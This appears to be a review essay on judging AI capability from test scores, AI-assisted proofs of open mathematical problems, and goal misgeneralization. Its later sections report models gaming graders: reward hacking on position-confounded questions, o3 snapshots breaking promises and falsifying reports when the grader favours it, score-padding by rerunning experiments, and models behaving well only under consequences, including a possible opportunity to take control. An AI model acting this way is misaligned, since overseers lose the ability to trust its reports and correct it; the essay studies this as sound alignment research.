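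Firestone recommends similar adjustments for comparisons between people and machines, such as putting people under a machine's constraints. Image-recognition networks, which have to choose from a fixed list of labels, label certain meaningless patterns "crossword puzzle". When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from such a list, their answers matched the networks' more often than chance would predict. Other failures remained after this kind of scrutiny. Nine convolutional networks scored at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same, although they easily learned whether one shape enclosed another. Firestone counts this as a real difference, but it is evidence about those nine networks and their training, not about every convolutional network.

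*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) applies the distinction to language models. Models have different constraints, such as a tendency to refuse odd requests, so Claude Opus 4.6's poor score on scrambled problems shows very little about its mathematical ability.

People could use "competence" to excuse any failure. Firestone's examples suggest a reasonable requirement that anyone who blames a failure on a constraint name the constraint, remove it, and show that the failure goes away.

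In *What Is It for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin define capability without appealing to hidden knowledge. They argue that, roughly, a model can do something if it would reliably succeed when it tried. Trying, in their sense, doesn't require a will. A model that refuses a question or answers in the wrong format hasn't tried, so its failure doesn't show that it lacks the capability. The definition also works sensibly for the opportunist described earlier. If an instruction to ignore the easy cue is enough to make that model work the items out, it has the capability but wasn't using it.

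It is hard to tell whether a model already had an ability when getting it to try takes further training. Training can bring out an existing ability, but it can also create one or teach the model a new trick. BERT's perfect HANS score after extra training, for example, seems to have come partly from new tricks. It seems fair to judge such results by how much the intervention could have taught the model. A one-line instruction not to guess contains almost no information about how to solve the problems, so success after it is good evidence that the ability was already there.

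"Reliably" also needs a threshold. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts a task as within a model's capability only if the chance of success per attempt exceeds some minimum, and treats rarer successes as possible luck. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines capability as a stable pattern over groups of similar items, so one wrong answer is not enough to diagnose a weakness, since it might come from ambiguous wording or a parsing error.

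### Lookup tables and heaps of heuristics

On Harding and Sharadin's definition, how a model succeeds doesn't matter as long as it would go on succeeding. The philosopher Ned Block had argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that whether behaviour is intelligent does depend on the process that produces it. He imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to everything a person might type in a conversation of limited length. Its conversation would be indistinguishable from an intelligent person's, but it would only be looking up each reply. Block concluded that no amount of behaviour can settle whether that behaviour is intelligent.

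This worry differs from the one about shortcuts because Block's machine never fails within its range. The machine is also physically impossible. If each word of a 1,000-word conversation could be followed by just two sensible words, it would need about 10³⁰¹ entries, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Behaviour can't logically rule out a lookup table, but it often can in practice for a real model of known size.

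Llama 3 8B had enough room to store all the sums it was tested on. There are about a million pairs of numbers up to 1,000, and storing their sums would take around 11 million bits, while the model can hold about 128 billion. It could therefore get a perfect score by lookup alone, and researchers had to examine its neurons to show that it was combining heuristics. There are about 10²⁰ pairs of ten-digit numbers, too many for the model to store, so a model that correctly added a random sample of them would have to be calculating in some way.

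Whether a large enough set of heuristics amounts to a capability depends on how the system performs outside the range those heuristics cover. For example, a system might have three crude rules that give the remainders when a sum is divided by 7, 11 and 13. No single rule comes close to giving the sum, but together they identify every sum from 0 to 1,000, because no two numbers in that range share all three remainders. Within that range, the system can add in every useful sense. The rules fail from 1,001 upward because the remainders repeat, so that 1,159 leaves the same remainders as 158. The system needs another rule to handle larger sums, while someone who knows column addition can use the same method.

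So the view is right about any range that the rules cover, and "general capability" is a claim about cases that nobody has checked. Finding heuristics inside a model doesn't refute that claim, but it is a reason to test the model outside the range where it could have learned them.

People rely on heuristics too. The paid workers who took the HANS test averaged 76%, and nobody concluded that they couldn't read English. Critics who compare a model with an ideal reasoner hold it to a standard that most people would fail. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* discusses this bias, which Cameron Buckner calls "anthropofabulation". Pointing it out is a good reply to the argument that a model lacks an ability because it uses heuristics.

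Equal scores don't necessarily mean the same thing for a person and a model. Inframethodology's *Performance and Competence*, a blog post about an interview with the roboticist Rodney Brooks, reports his argument that we can infer general competence from one impressive performance in people but not in machines. We know from long experience which human abilities go together. Someone who can explain a legal ruling can almost certainly count the people in the courtroom. For models, researchers have to establish such connections one at a time.

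### Proofs of open problems

Most doubts about test scores arise because the people who wrote the test left patterns in it or published the answers. Open mathematical problems have no answer key, and in November 2026 AI systems contributed to proofs of two famous ones.

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude. The other result, VP ≠ VNP, is an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem, and Anthropic and OpenAI published separate proofs of it within hours of each other. It concerns the permanent of a matrix, which adds up the same products of entries as the better-known determinant but leaves out the minus signs. The determinant of an n × n matrix takes a number of additions and multiplications that grows only as a polynomial in n. Aaronson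 (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives the new lower bounds for the permanent:

Anthropic: exp(Ω((log n)^(4/3)))

OpenAI: exp(Ω((log n)^(5/4)))

Ω here means "at least some constant times". Both grow faster than any polynomial, but far more slowly than the roughly 2ⁿ steps of the best known method.

A model could not have produced these results by reacting to a familiar phrase. Mathematicians had long expected the Riemann hypothesis to be true, so a model could have answered "true" from the name alone, and the answer would have been worthless. Alpöge instead released 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. In such a test the derivation is the answer, so a model cannot get it right by an unacceptable method. The first two premises therefore hold almost automatically.

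A system could still have cheated by proving a subtly different statement or exploiting a bug in the checker. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how volunteers ruled out both. They took the statement from Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, where experts had already vetted it. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched that statement. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Two of these checkers have formal proofs showing that they can't accept an invalid proof.

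Copying is not a likely explanation either. Another mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, had been working without AI on his own unfinished proof, but *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes it as a different proof.

These proofs establish that AI systems can contribute decisively to solving previously unsolved problems. The disagreement is over the third premise, which concerns other cases.

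Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, stresses that Alpöge guided the work for months, and thinks that current AI could not have done it alone. Alpöge's own account, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, supports the claim that he guided the work. He had combined two ideas in a simplified setting and steered Claude towards the corresponding situation for the full problem. But he also writes that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", and credits it with a startling choice for the length of a chain of constructions central to the argument.

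The human share looks smaller in the other result, which came out the day after Marcus wrote, though people still chose the problem. According to 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, Anthropic attributes the proof to an internal version of Claude, which also wrote the paper and translated the argument into Lean. The same article reports that Tom Gur, a researcher at Cambridge, thinks the advance goes far beyond mathematicians' previous techniques.

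Search also makes results harder to interpret. A model that finds a valid argument once in a hundred attempts is unreliable on its own, but with 500 independent attempts and a checker that never errs, its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99.3%. A published proof therefore shows what the model, the checker and the computing budget can do together, but shows little about the model's success rate per attempt.

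Marcus goes further and compares the Riemann proof to Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory, which he calls brute force. Blind search can't be the whole explanation, because the number of possible arguments grows exponentially with length, as the number of possible conversations does in Block's example. A checker helps only once there are intermediate steps worth checking, and choosing those steps is much of what mathematicians mean by ability.

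The remaining question is how far these methods extend beyond mathematics. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that they should extend to anything with a definite test, including AI research. He also answers the suspicion that AI companies choose famous problems that happen to suit their models, noting that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign. Marcus replies in effect that definite tests are rare outside mathematics, and that Lean and Mathlib have no counterpart in medicine or business. Both think the methods' reach depends on definite tests, but they disagree about how many tasks lack them. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, leaves open that models might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

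Even within mathematics, AI systems may do better on familiar problems. In June 2026, the First Proof project gave AI systems ten research problems whose solutions mathematicians had found but not yet published. The best system solved six or seven (Howlett, 2026, *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*). Lauren Williams of Harvard, a member of the project, suggested that the unsolved problems were not necessarily harder but were further from published work (王, 2026, *最严苛数学能力测试结果出炉*). The November proofs have made that score out of date, but nobody has repeated the comparison of familiar and unfamiliar problems on a larger set.

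De Toffoli and Duede object in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should give people understanding, which this one so far has not. That is a serious point about what mathematics is for, but it doesn't affect whether the system relied on shallow cues.

### Inventing a method and forecasting results

A month before the Riemann proof, the research group Epoch AI published a test on which leading models did badly. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a new way of training language models. The target was the improvement achieved by Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recently published technique that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 15% of that improvement after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable 5's achieved none.

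The task had a numerical score, so this result complicates the idea that models excel wherever success can be tested. The score was noisy and took substantial resources to obtain, whereas chance plays no part in whether Lean accepts a proof. Both models exploited the noise by rerunning nearly identical experiments and keeping the best result. If a useless method's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will average about 1.5 points above the method's true level.

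GPT-6 Astra, whose training data probably included the paper, got the highest score with a partial reconstruction of the paper's method, but it still fell short of the original. This suggests that the difficulty lay in carrying out the idea as well as in coming up with it.

Epoch AI set a high standard, though, by measuring the models against a single successful paper rather than against what a typical researcher would achieve with the same time and equipment. Many human attempts to invent a training method also fail. Judging models this way is close to the bias that Buckner describes. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models averaged 65% on a broader set of tasks from Epoch AI's daily work, including graphic design and research planning.

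In forecasting, too, good scores on one kind of question may not carry over to another. Wu, Lu and colleagues turned 4,760 scientific results from January 2024 to March 2026 into questions about whether, how and when each would come about (*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, 2026). For results published after its training data ended, GPT-5.4 identified which of four approaches had worked 79% of the time. On whether a result would appear by a given date, it scored 49%, and none of the six models tested scored above 53%. GPT-5.4's predicted dates were nine and a half months too late on average.

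The study shows a large gap between kinds of question, but its evidence for a weakness specific to forecasting is weaker. GPT-5.4 scored only about 50% on yes/no questions about results from before its training data ended, no better than on questions about later results. It may never have learned about those earlier papers, or the questions may be very hard even for someone with the relevant knowledge.

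The yes/no questions can also penalise sensible reasoning. GPT-5.4 was asked whether a narrow finding about opioid drugs would appear by December 2025, and it answered no because any finding so specific was unlikely to appear by then. That reasoning is usually right, but the researchers built the questions from published results and altered versions of them, so about 43% of the answers were yes.

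The 79% may also overstate the models' capability. When GPT-5.4 had to propose an approach itself, graders gave its proposals 3.3 out of 10 for matching the approach that had worked. Recognising a good idea is easier than having one, and the wording of the answer options may also have helped. Running the models on the options alone would show whether it did. A proposal that doesn't match could still be good, and the models' proposals scored between 4.8 and 6.0 for feasibility.

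### Errors in both directions

A single score can be too high for one reason and too low for another:

score = a(1 − m) + (1 − a)g

Here a is the share of items that the model can really solve, m is the share of those that the test marks wrong anyway, and g is the share of the remaining items that it gets right through shortcuts or luck. Three invented tests show what can happen:

| Test | Can really solve (a) | Wrongly marked (m) | Right by shortcut or luck (g) | Score |
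|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full of cues | 50% | 0% | 50% | 75% |
| Faulty answer key | 90% | 30% | 0% | 63% |
| Both problems | 80% | 20% | 80% | 80% |

The model with the weaker ability gets the better score in the first two rows.

The two kinds of error tend to occur in different kinds of benchmark. Models can use shortcuts when test items share regularities, which are common in large sets that paid workers or templates produced quickly. Faulty answer keys are more common among very hard questions, because few people can check them. A test can also hide an ability by presenting the task in a form that the model handles badly, as the image version of ConceptARC did with o3. Easy benchmarks may therefore overstate what a model can do, while expert ones may understate it.

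In the third row, the errors cancel, so the score happens to be right. Removing the cues from that test without changing its answer key would reduce g to zero and the score to 64%, making the score less accurate.

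## What good behaviour shows about the learned goal

A model with a general capability may still use it for something its designers never wanted. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent (a program that chooses its own actions) that had learned to visit coloured spheres in a simulated landscape. It gained points for visiting them in the right order and lost points for mistakes, and during training a partner sometimes showed it the right order. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck. When they instead gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it followed the partner skilfully around the obstacles, kept losing points, and scored far lower than an agent that moved at random.

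Turning the agent's view upside down took away its ability. Changing its partner left the ability intact but revealed that the agent had learned to follow its partner rather than to find the right order. Researchers call this second failure goal misgeneralization. It differs from rewarding the wrong thing, because the points were correct throughout training.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, say that goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent earns little reward in new conditions because it still acts capably but appears to pursue a different reward. Shah and colleagues add that the model must be able to do the intended task in the new conditions, if necessary after a little tuning. They define a goal as a task that the model's behaviour accomplishes, whether or not the model represents or wants it.

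To make "appears to pursue" precise, Langosco and colleagues compare two probabilities and count an agent as goal-directed if

P(path | agent with some goal) > P(path | mechanism with no goal)

The method compares an average over many possible goals with an average over many possible mechanisms. In a small grid maze, it gave a 99.99% probability of goal-directedness to an agent that walked to where the goal used to be, and 7% to one that got stuck after its starting point moved. In richer environments, the calculation quickly becomes impractical.

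### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of each level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns ten points for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues always put the coin at the far right during training. When they later moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

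The agent's network had one part that chose actions and another that estimated future reward. The estimates were much higher near the end of the level, and whether a coin was present made no discernible difference to them. The researchers then made the end wall passable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran through it every time, although its estimated reward was highest just before the wall. One part of the network had apparently learned to go right and the other to value being at the wall, so such a network may not have a single goal.

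An agent that runs to the right will hit many coins by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up study, the standard agent got the coin in 59.1% of levels, while a program that only moved and jumped to the right at random got it in 55.5%. The agent achieved about 8% of the possible improvement over this program, and even that may only reflect its skill at avoiding obstacles. Shah and colleagues found that their CoinRun agent earned nearly the same reward when the coin was invisible.

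Langosco and colleagues reported that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels made the agent much better at pursuing it. In the replication by Shah and colleagues, varying the coin's position within the last 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

The goal learned in CoinRun, "go right", is close to an ordinary shortcut. It is about as simple as sorting stars from moons by their location, and a few exceptions were enough to correct it. The experiment shows that correct rewards don't guarantee that an agent learns the intended goal, but it provides little evidence about what happens when training is varied or when the alternative goal is more complicated.

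### Which features of a goal carry over

In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then let it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in its training had indicated whether colour or shape mattered, so neither choice was clearly wrong.

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied this more systematically with 108 maze agents and found that shape usually mattered more than colour. The two studies used different objects and networks, so which feature is easier to learn evidently depends on such details.

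Brown and Young also asked whether the agents' choices between unfamiliar pairs of objects were consistent. They gave each object a score and modelled the choices as

P(chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. So the agents had learned fairly orderly preferences that training had never directly rewarded.

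Most of these agents had trained on one target object and then on another. After the second stage, they often still preferred features of the first target, even if the second target lacked them. If the two targets shared a feature, the agents learned less about the new one, much as in gradient starvation. An agent's behaviour on its latest task can therefore conceal preferences left over from earlier training. Language models also go through several stages of training, but these agents were small networks in simple mazes.

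### Robots that follow the scene

Robot policies, networks that turn camera images and an instruction in words into movements, are a more practical example. *When Listening Becomes Easier*, the study that swapped instructions and visual cues, used a simulated test with two tasks, each filmed from its own camera angle during training. The researchers then swapped the angles and counted the robot as taking a shortcut whenever it first closed its gripper nearer the bowl for the other task.

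They also tried a treatment called task scrubbing. It doesn't remove the cue from the picture. A small classifier learns to identify the task from the network's visual features, while training changes those features to make the classifier fail. The features keep shifting, so the instruction becomes the more reliable guide. These are average results, in percent, for the largest difference in camera angle:

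| Model | Success, familiar pairs | Success, swapped pairs | Shortcut rate, swapped pairs | Success after scrubbing, swapped pairs | Shortcut rate after scrubbing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 70 | 0 | 99 | 48 | 0 |
| π0.5 | 66 | 0 | 100 | 28 | 28 |
| MiniVLA | 50 | 0 | 100 | 26 | 0 |
| SmolVLA-V1 | 37 | 4 | 45 | 64 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 62 | 10 | 0 | 73 | 0 |

π0 and SmolVLA had similar success rates but failed in different ways. π0 almost always reached for the bowl that matched the camera angle, while SmolVLA never did and failed at most of its attempts. Only π0's failure looks like the pursuit of a different task, though the shortcut rate doesn't show whether π0 could have completed that task.

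The range from 0% to 100% also shows that the training data alone don't determine the outcome. Neither the size of a model's vision-language component nor the model's general test scores predicted how it would behave.

On a physical robot, the researchers paired each instruction with a cup colour and a background. When they swapped the pairings, SmolVLA-V1 followed the colour and background cues in all 40 trials. With scrubbing, it followed the instruction in all 40, but the researchers trained only one network for each condition. In the simulated test, one of three scrubbed π0.5 networks still took the shortcut about 90% of the time. The researchers had also used results on swapped pairs to choose the strength of the scrubbing, so a designer who didn't suspect the cue might not have found the right setting.

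After scrubbing, a simple classifier could still identify the task from the visual features. The networks still represented the cue but had mostly stopped acting on it.

### Working out one answer and choosing another

A model can also contain information about the right answer without using it to choose. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, built a version of CoinRun for language models. They turned school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and made option A correct in every training question, so a model earned the same reward whether it solved the problem or just chose A.

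Once the options were shuffled, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 99% of the time and got 26% right, compared with 67% for the same model trained on shuffled options. The larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept solving the problems, but Llama 3.1 8B, which is larger than some of them, fell to 31%.

Some models could still do the mathematics. According to an AI judge, Qwen2.5-3B reached the right answer in its reasoning but chose a wrong option on 66% of the questions. A model that always chose A would be wrong on about 75%, so Qwen2.5-3B had apparently kept most of its ability. A cruder check, which compared the last number in the reasoning with the answer, gave 19%. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but both figures were far higher than after training on shuffled options.

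The rule also spread beyond mathematics. Mishra and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-1.5B a choice between a harmful option and honest work. It chose the harmful option 84% of the time when that was option A, and never when it was option B. The test used a single prompt, but it shows that bad behaviour can be as poor a guide to a model's aims as good behaviour. Someone who saw only one order might have concluded that the model preferred harm, or that it was reliably honest.

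### From shortcuts to proxy goals

Training rewards what a model does, and several aims can produce the same behaviour. Networks have often learned an easy cue when it worked as well as the intended solution. Good behaviour in training is therefore weak evidence that a model has the intended aim.

Training largely rewards behaviour, since the usual methods score only a model's outputs, but rewards aren't the only influence on what a model learns. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) describes attempts to influence how models generalise by first training them on documents about the desired principles. *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, an essay on predicting AI motivations from training, acknowledges that its approach leaves out how reflection might change a model's motivations.

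Several aims can produce the same behaviour. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* observes that some people expect advanced AI to seek reward, others expect it to follow a mixture of habits or pursue an almost arbitrary long-term goal, and all of them argue that training would favour the resulting behaviour. AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast* adds aims such as knowledge or power, which are useful for many tasks. Still, varied training rules out many simpler alternatives, such as always choosing option A, because a model that did that couldn't earn rewards on thousands of different tasks.

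Some alternative goals remain consistent with good behaviour because they depend on something that stayed the same throughout training. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned before the pandemic to book restaurants for a user's meetings with friends. Its goal might be to arrange meetings the way she prefers, or to arrange them in restaurants, and it would behave the same way with either goal until she wanted a video call.

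The argument is weakest in moving from easy cues to aims in general. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to produce the failure, so those examples are little evidence of how common it is. The intended aim may also be easy to learn. The CoinRun agent had to discover from pixels that coins mattered, whereas a language model has read a great deal about honesty and helpfulness before anyone rewards it for either. If the model already has the intended concept, training may only have to connect it to the model's behaviour.

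This is a good reason not to assume that capable models will repeat CoinRun's mistake. But having the concept isn't enough. Qwen2.5-3B worked out the right answer and then chose another. Models also learn about graders, tests and rewards from the same text, which makes some alternative aims easier to learn too.

### When the proxy is the grader's approval

A grader is whatever scores a model's outputs, such as a program that runs tests on its code. A model that aims to do what the grader approves has to work out what the grader will approve and then produce it, which usually means doing the task well. That goal is therefore neither a local cue nor a shallow heuristic. Shah and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a programming system that aims to have people accept its code. For a long time, its best strategy might be to write useful code.

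Cases where an easy cue fails push training towards the intended solution, but cases where the grader errs push training away from it. Suppose a grader judges 98% of tasks as the designers would and rewards the wrong behaviour on the other 2%. A fully capable model with the intended aim earns the reward on 98% of tasks, while an equally capable model that aims for the grader's approval earns it on all of them. This difference may be too small to matter if the grader rarely errs, and a model that misjudges the grader would lose some of the advantage.

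Evidence that a model no longer relies on local cues doesn't establish what its goal is. The model could pass every cue-conflict test and prove hard theorems while aiming only for approval. More ability may make the problem worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that if a system plans with a mistaken idea of what is valuable, a better understanding of the world lets it pursue the wrong goal more competently.

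In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for reward-seeking in snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. They made two copies of each snapshot and trained both on invented documents. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who want honesty. For the other, they swapped these preferences. The documents described both the grader and the leaders because a model that learned only about the grader might infer that the leaders wanted the same thing.

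Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, although it needed the tool to finish a programming task. This is how often it broke the promise:

| Snapshot | Grader rewards finishing, leaders want honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leaders want finishing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

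The late snapshot's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. A similar pattern appeared in a task that gave the model an incentive to falsify a report. The researchers also tested harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 evaluations, the model sided with the grader more as training went on, while its choices between other parties, such as users and company leaders, changed much less.

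This is strong evidence that a capable model can represent what its developers want and still act on something else. But it comes from one training run, and we can infer little from it about how the released o3 behaves. A model might also treat the grader as better evidence of what the company really wants than its leaders' statements, and follow the grader in a misguided attempt to serve the developers.

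The method gave mostly correct results on models that the researchers had trained to please a known party, though it did less well on the one trained to please users. It also detected a large change in an open model that had learned to cheat on programming tests during another group's training. On one choice of programming style, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 points.

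### Tests that could separate the aims

Moving the coin, swapping the instructions and reversing beliefs about the grader are all cue-conflict tests of a model's goal, so researchers must suspect a particular alternative goal before they can test for it.

*Alignment via Generalization* (2026) proposes a broader check that judges a model both on new examples and on measures of the intended aim that its training didn't use. For example, training might reward a self-driving car for driving like a human, and a separate test might measure comfort or safety. This could expose an alternative that nobody had named, but only if the alternative does badly on one of the new measures.

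Researchers can also train a model on situations where the goals diverge. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a way to do this without knowing the alternative goal in advance. The method assumes that such situations are available for training and that the reward in them reliably favours the true goal. Those assumptions are reasonable for CoinRun, but they fail when the alternative goal is the grader's approval, because the reward comes from the grader and can never penalise pleasing it. Better grading would bring the two goals closer together in training, but would not show which one the model had learned.

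Looking inside the model avoids some of these problems. A classifier that finds a concept in a network shows only that the network represents it, so researchers also have to change the representation and see whether the behaviour changes. Højmark and colleagues cite a case in which Anthropic weakened Claude Fable 5's representation of the grader. This changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training, which suggests that the representation had been guiding its actions. Suppressing a concept isn't necessarily a remedy, though, because it can also reduce performance on tasks that legitimately need the concept (*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, 2026).

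A negative result is harder to interpret. If reversing a model's beliefs about the grader had no effect, the model might not care about the grader, or the documents might not have changed what it believed. Højmark and colleagues also warn that a more capable model may notice that someone has altered its beliefs.

Behavioural tests are least reliable for a model that behaves well because it expects bad behaviour to have consequences. Shah and colleagues point out that such a model would act the same throughout training as one with the intended aim. The two could act differently where the consequences no longer applied, but the situations that matter most, such as a real opportunity to take control, are too dangerous to create as a test. A simulated opportunity is informative only if the model believes it is real.
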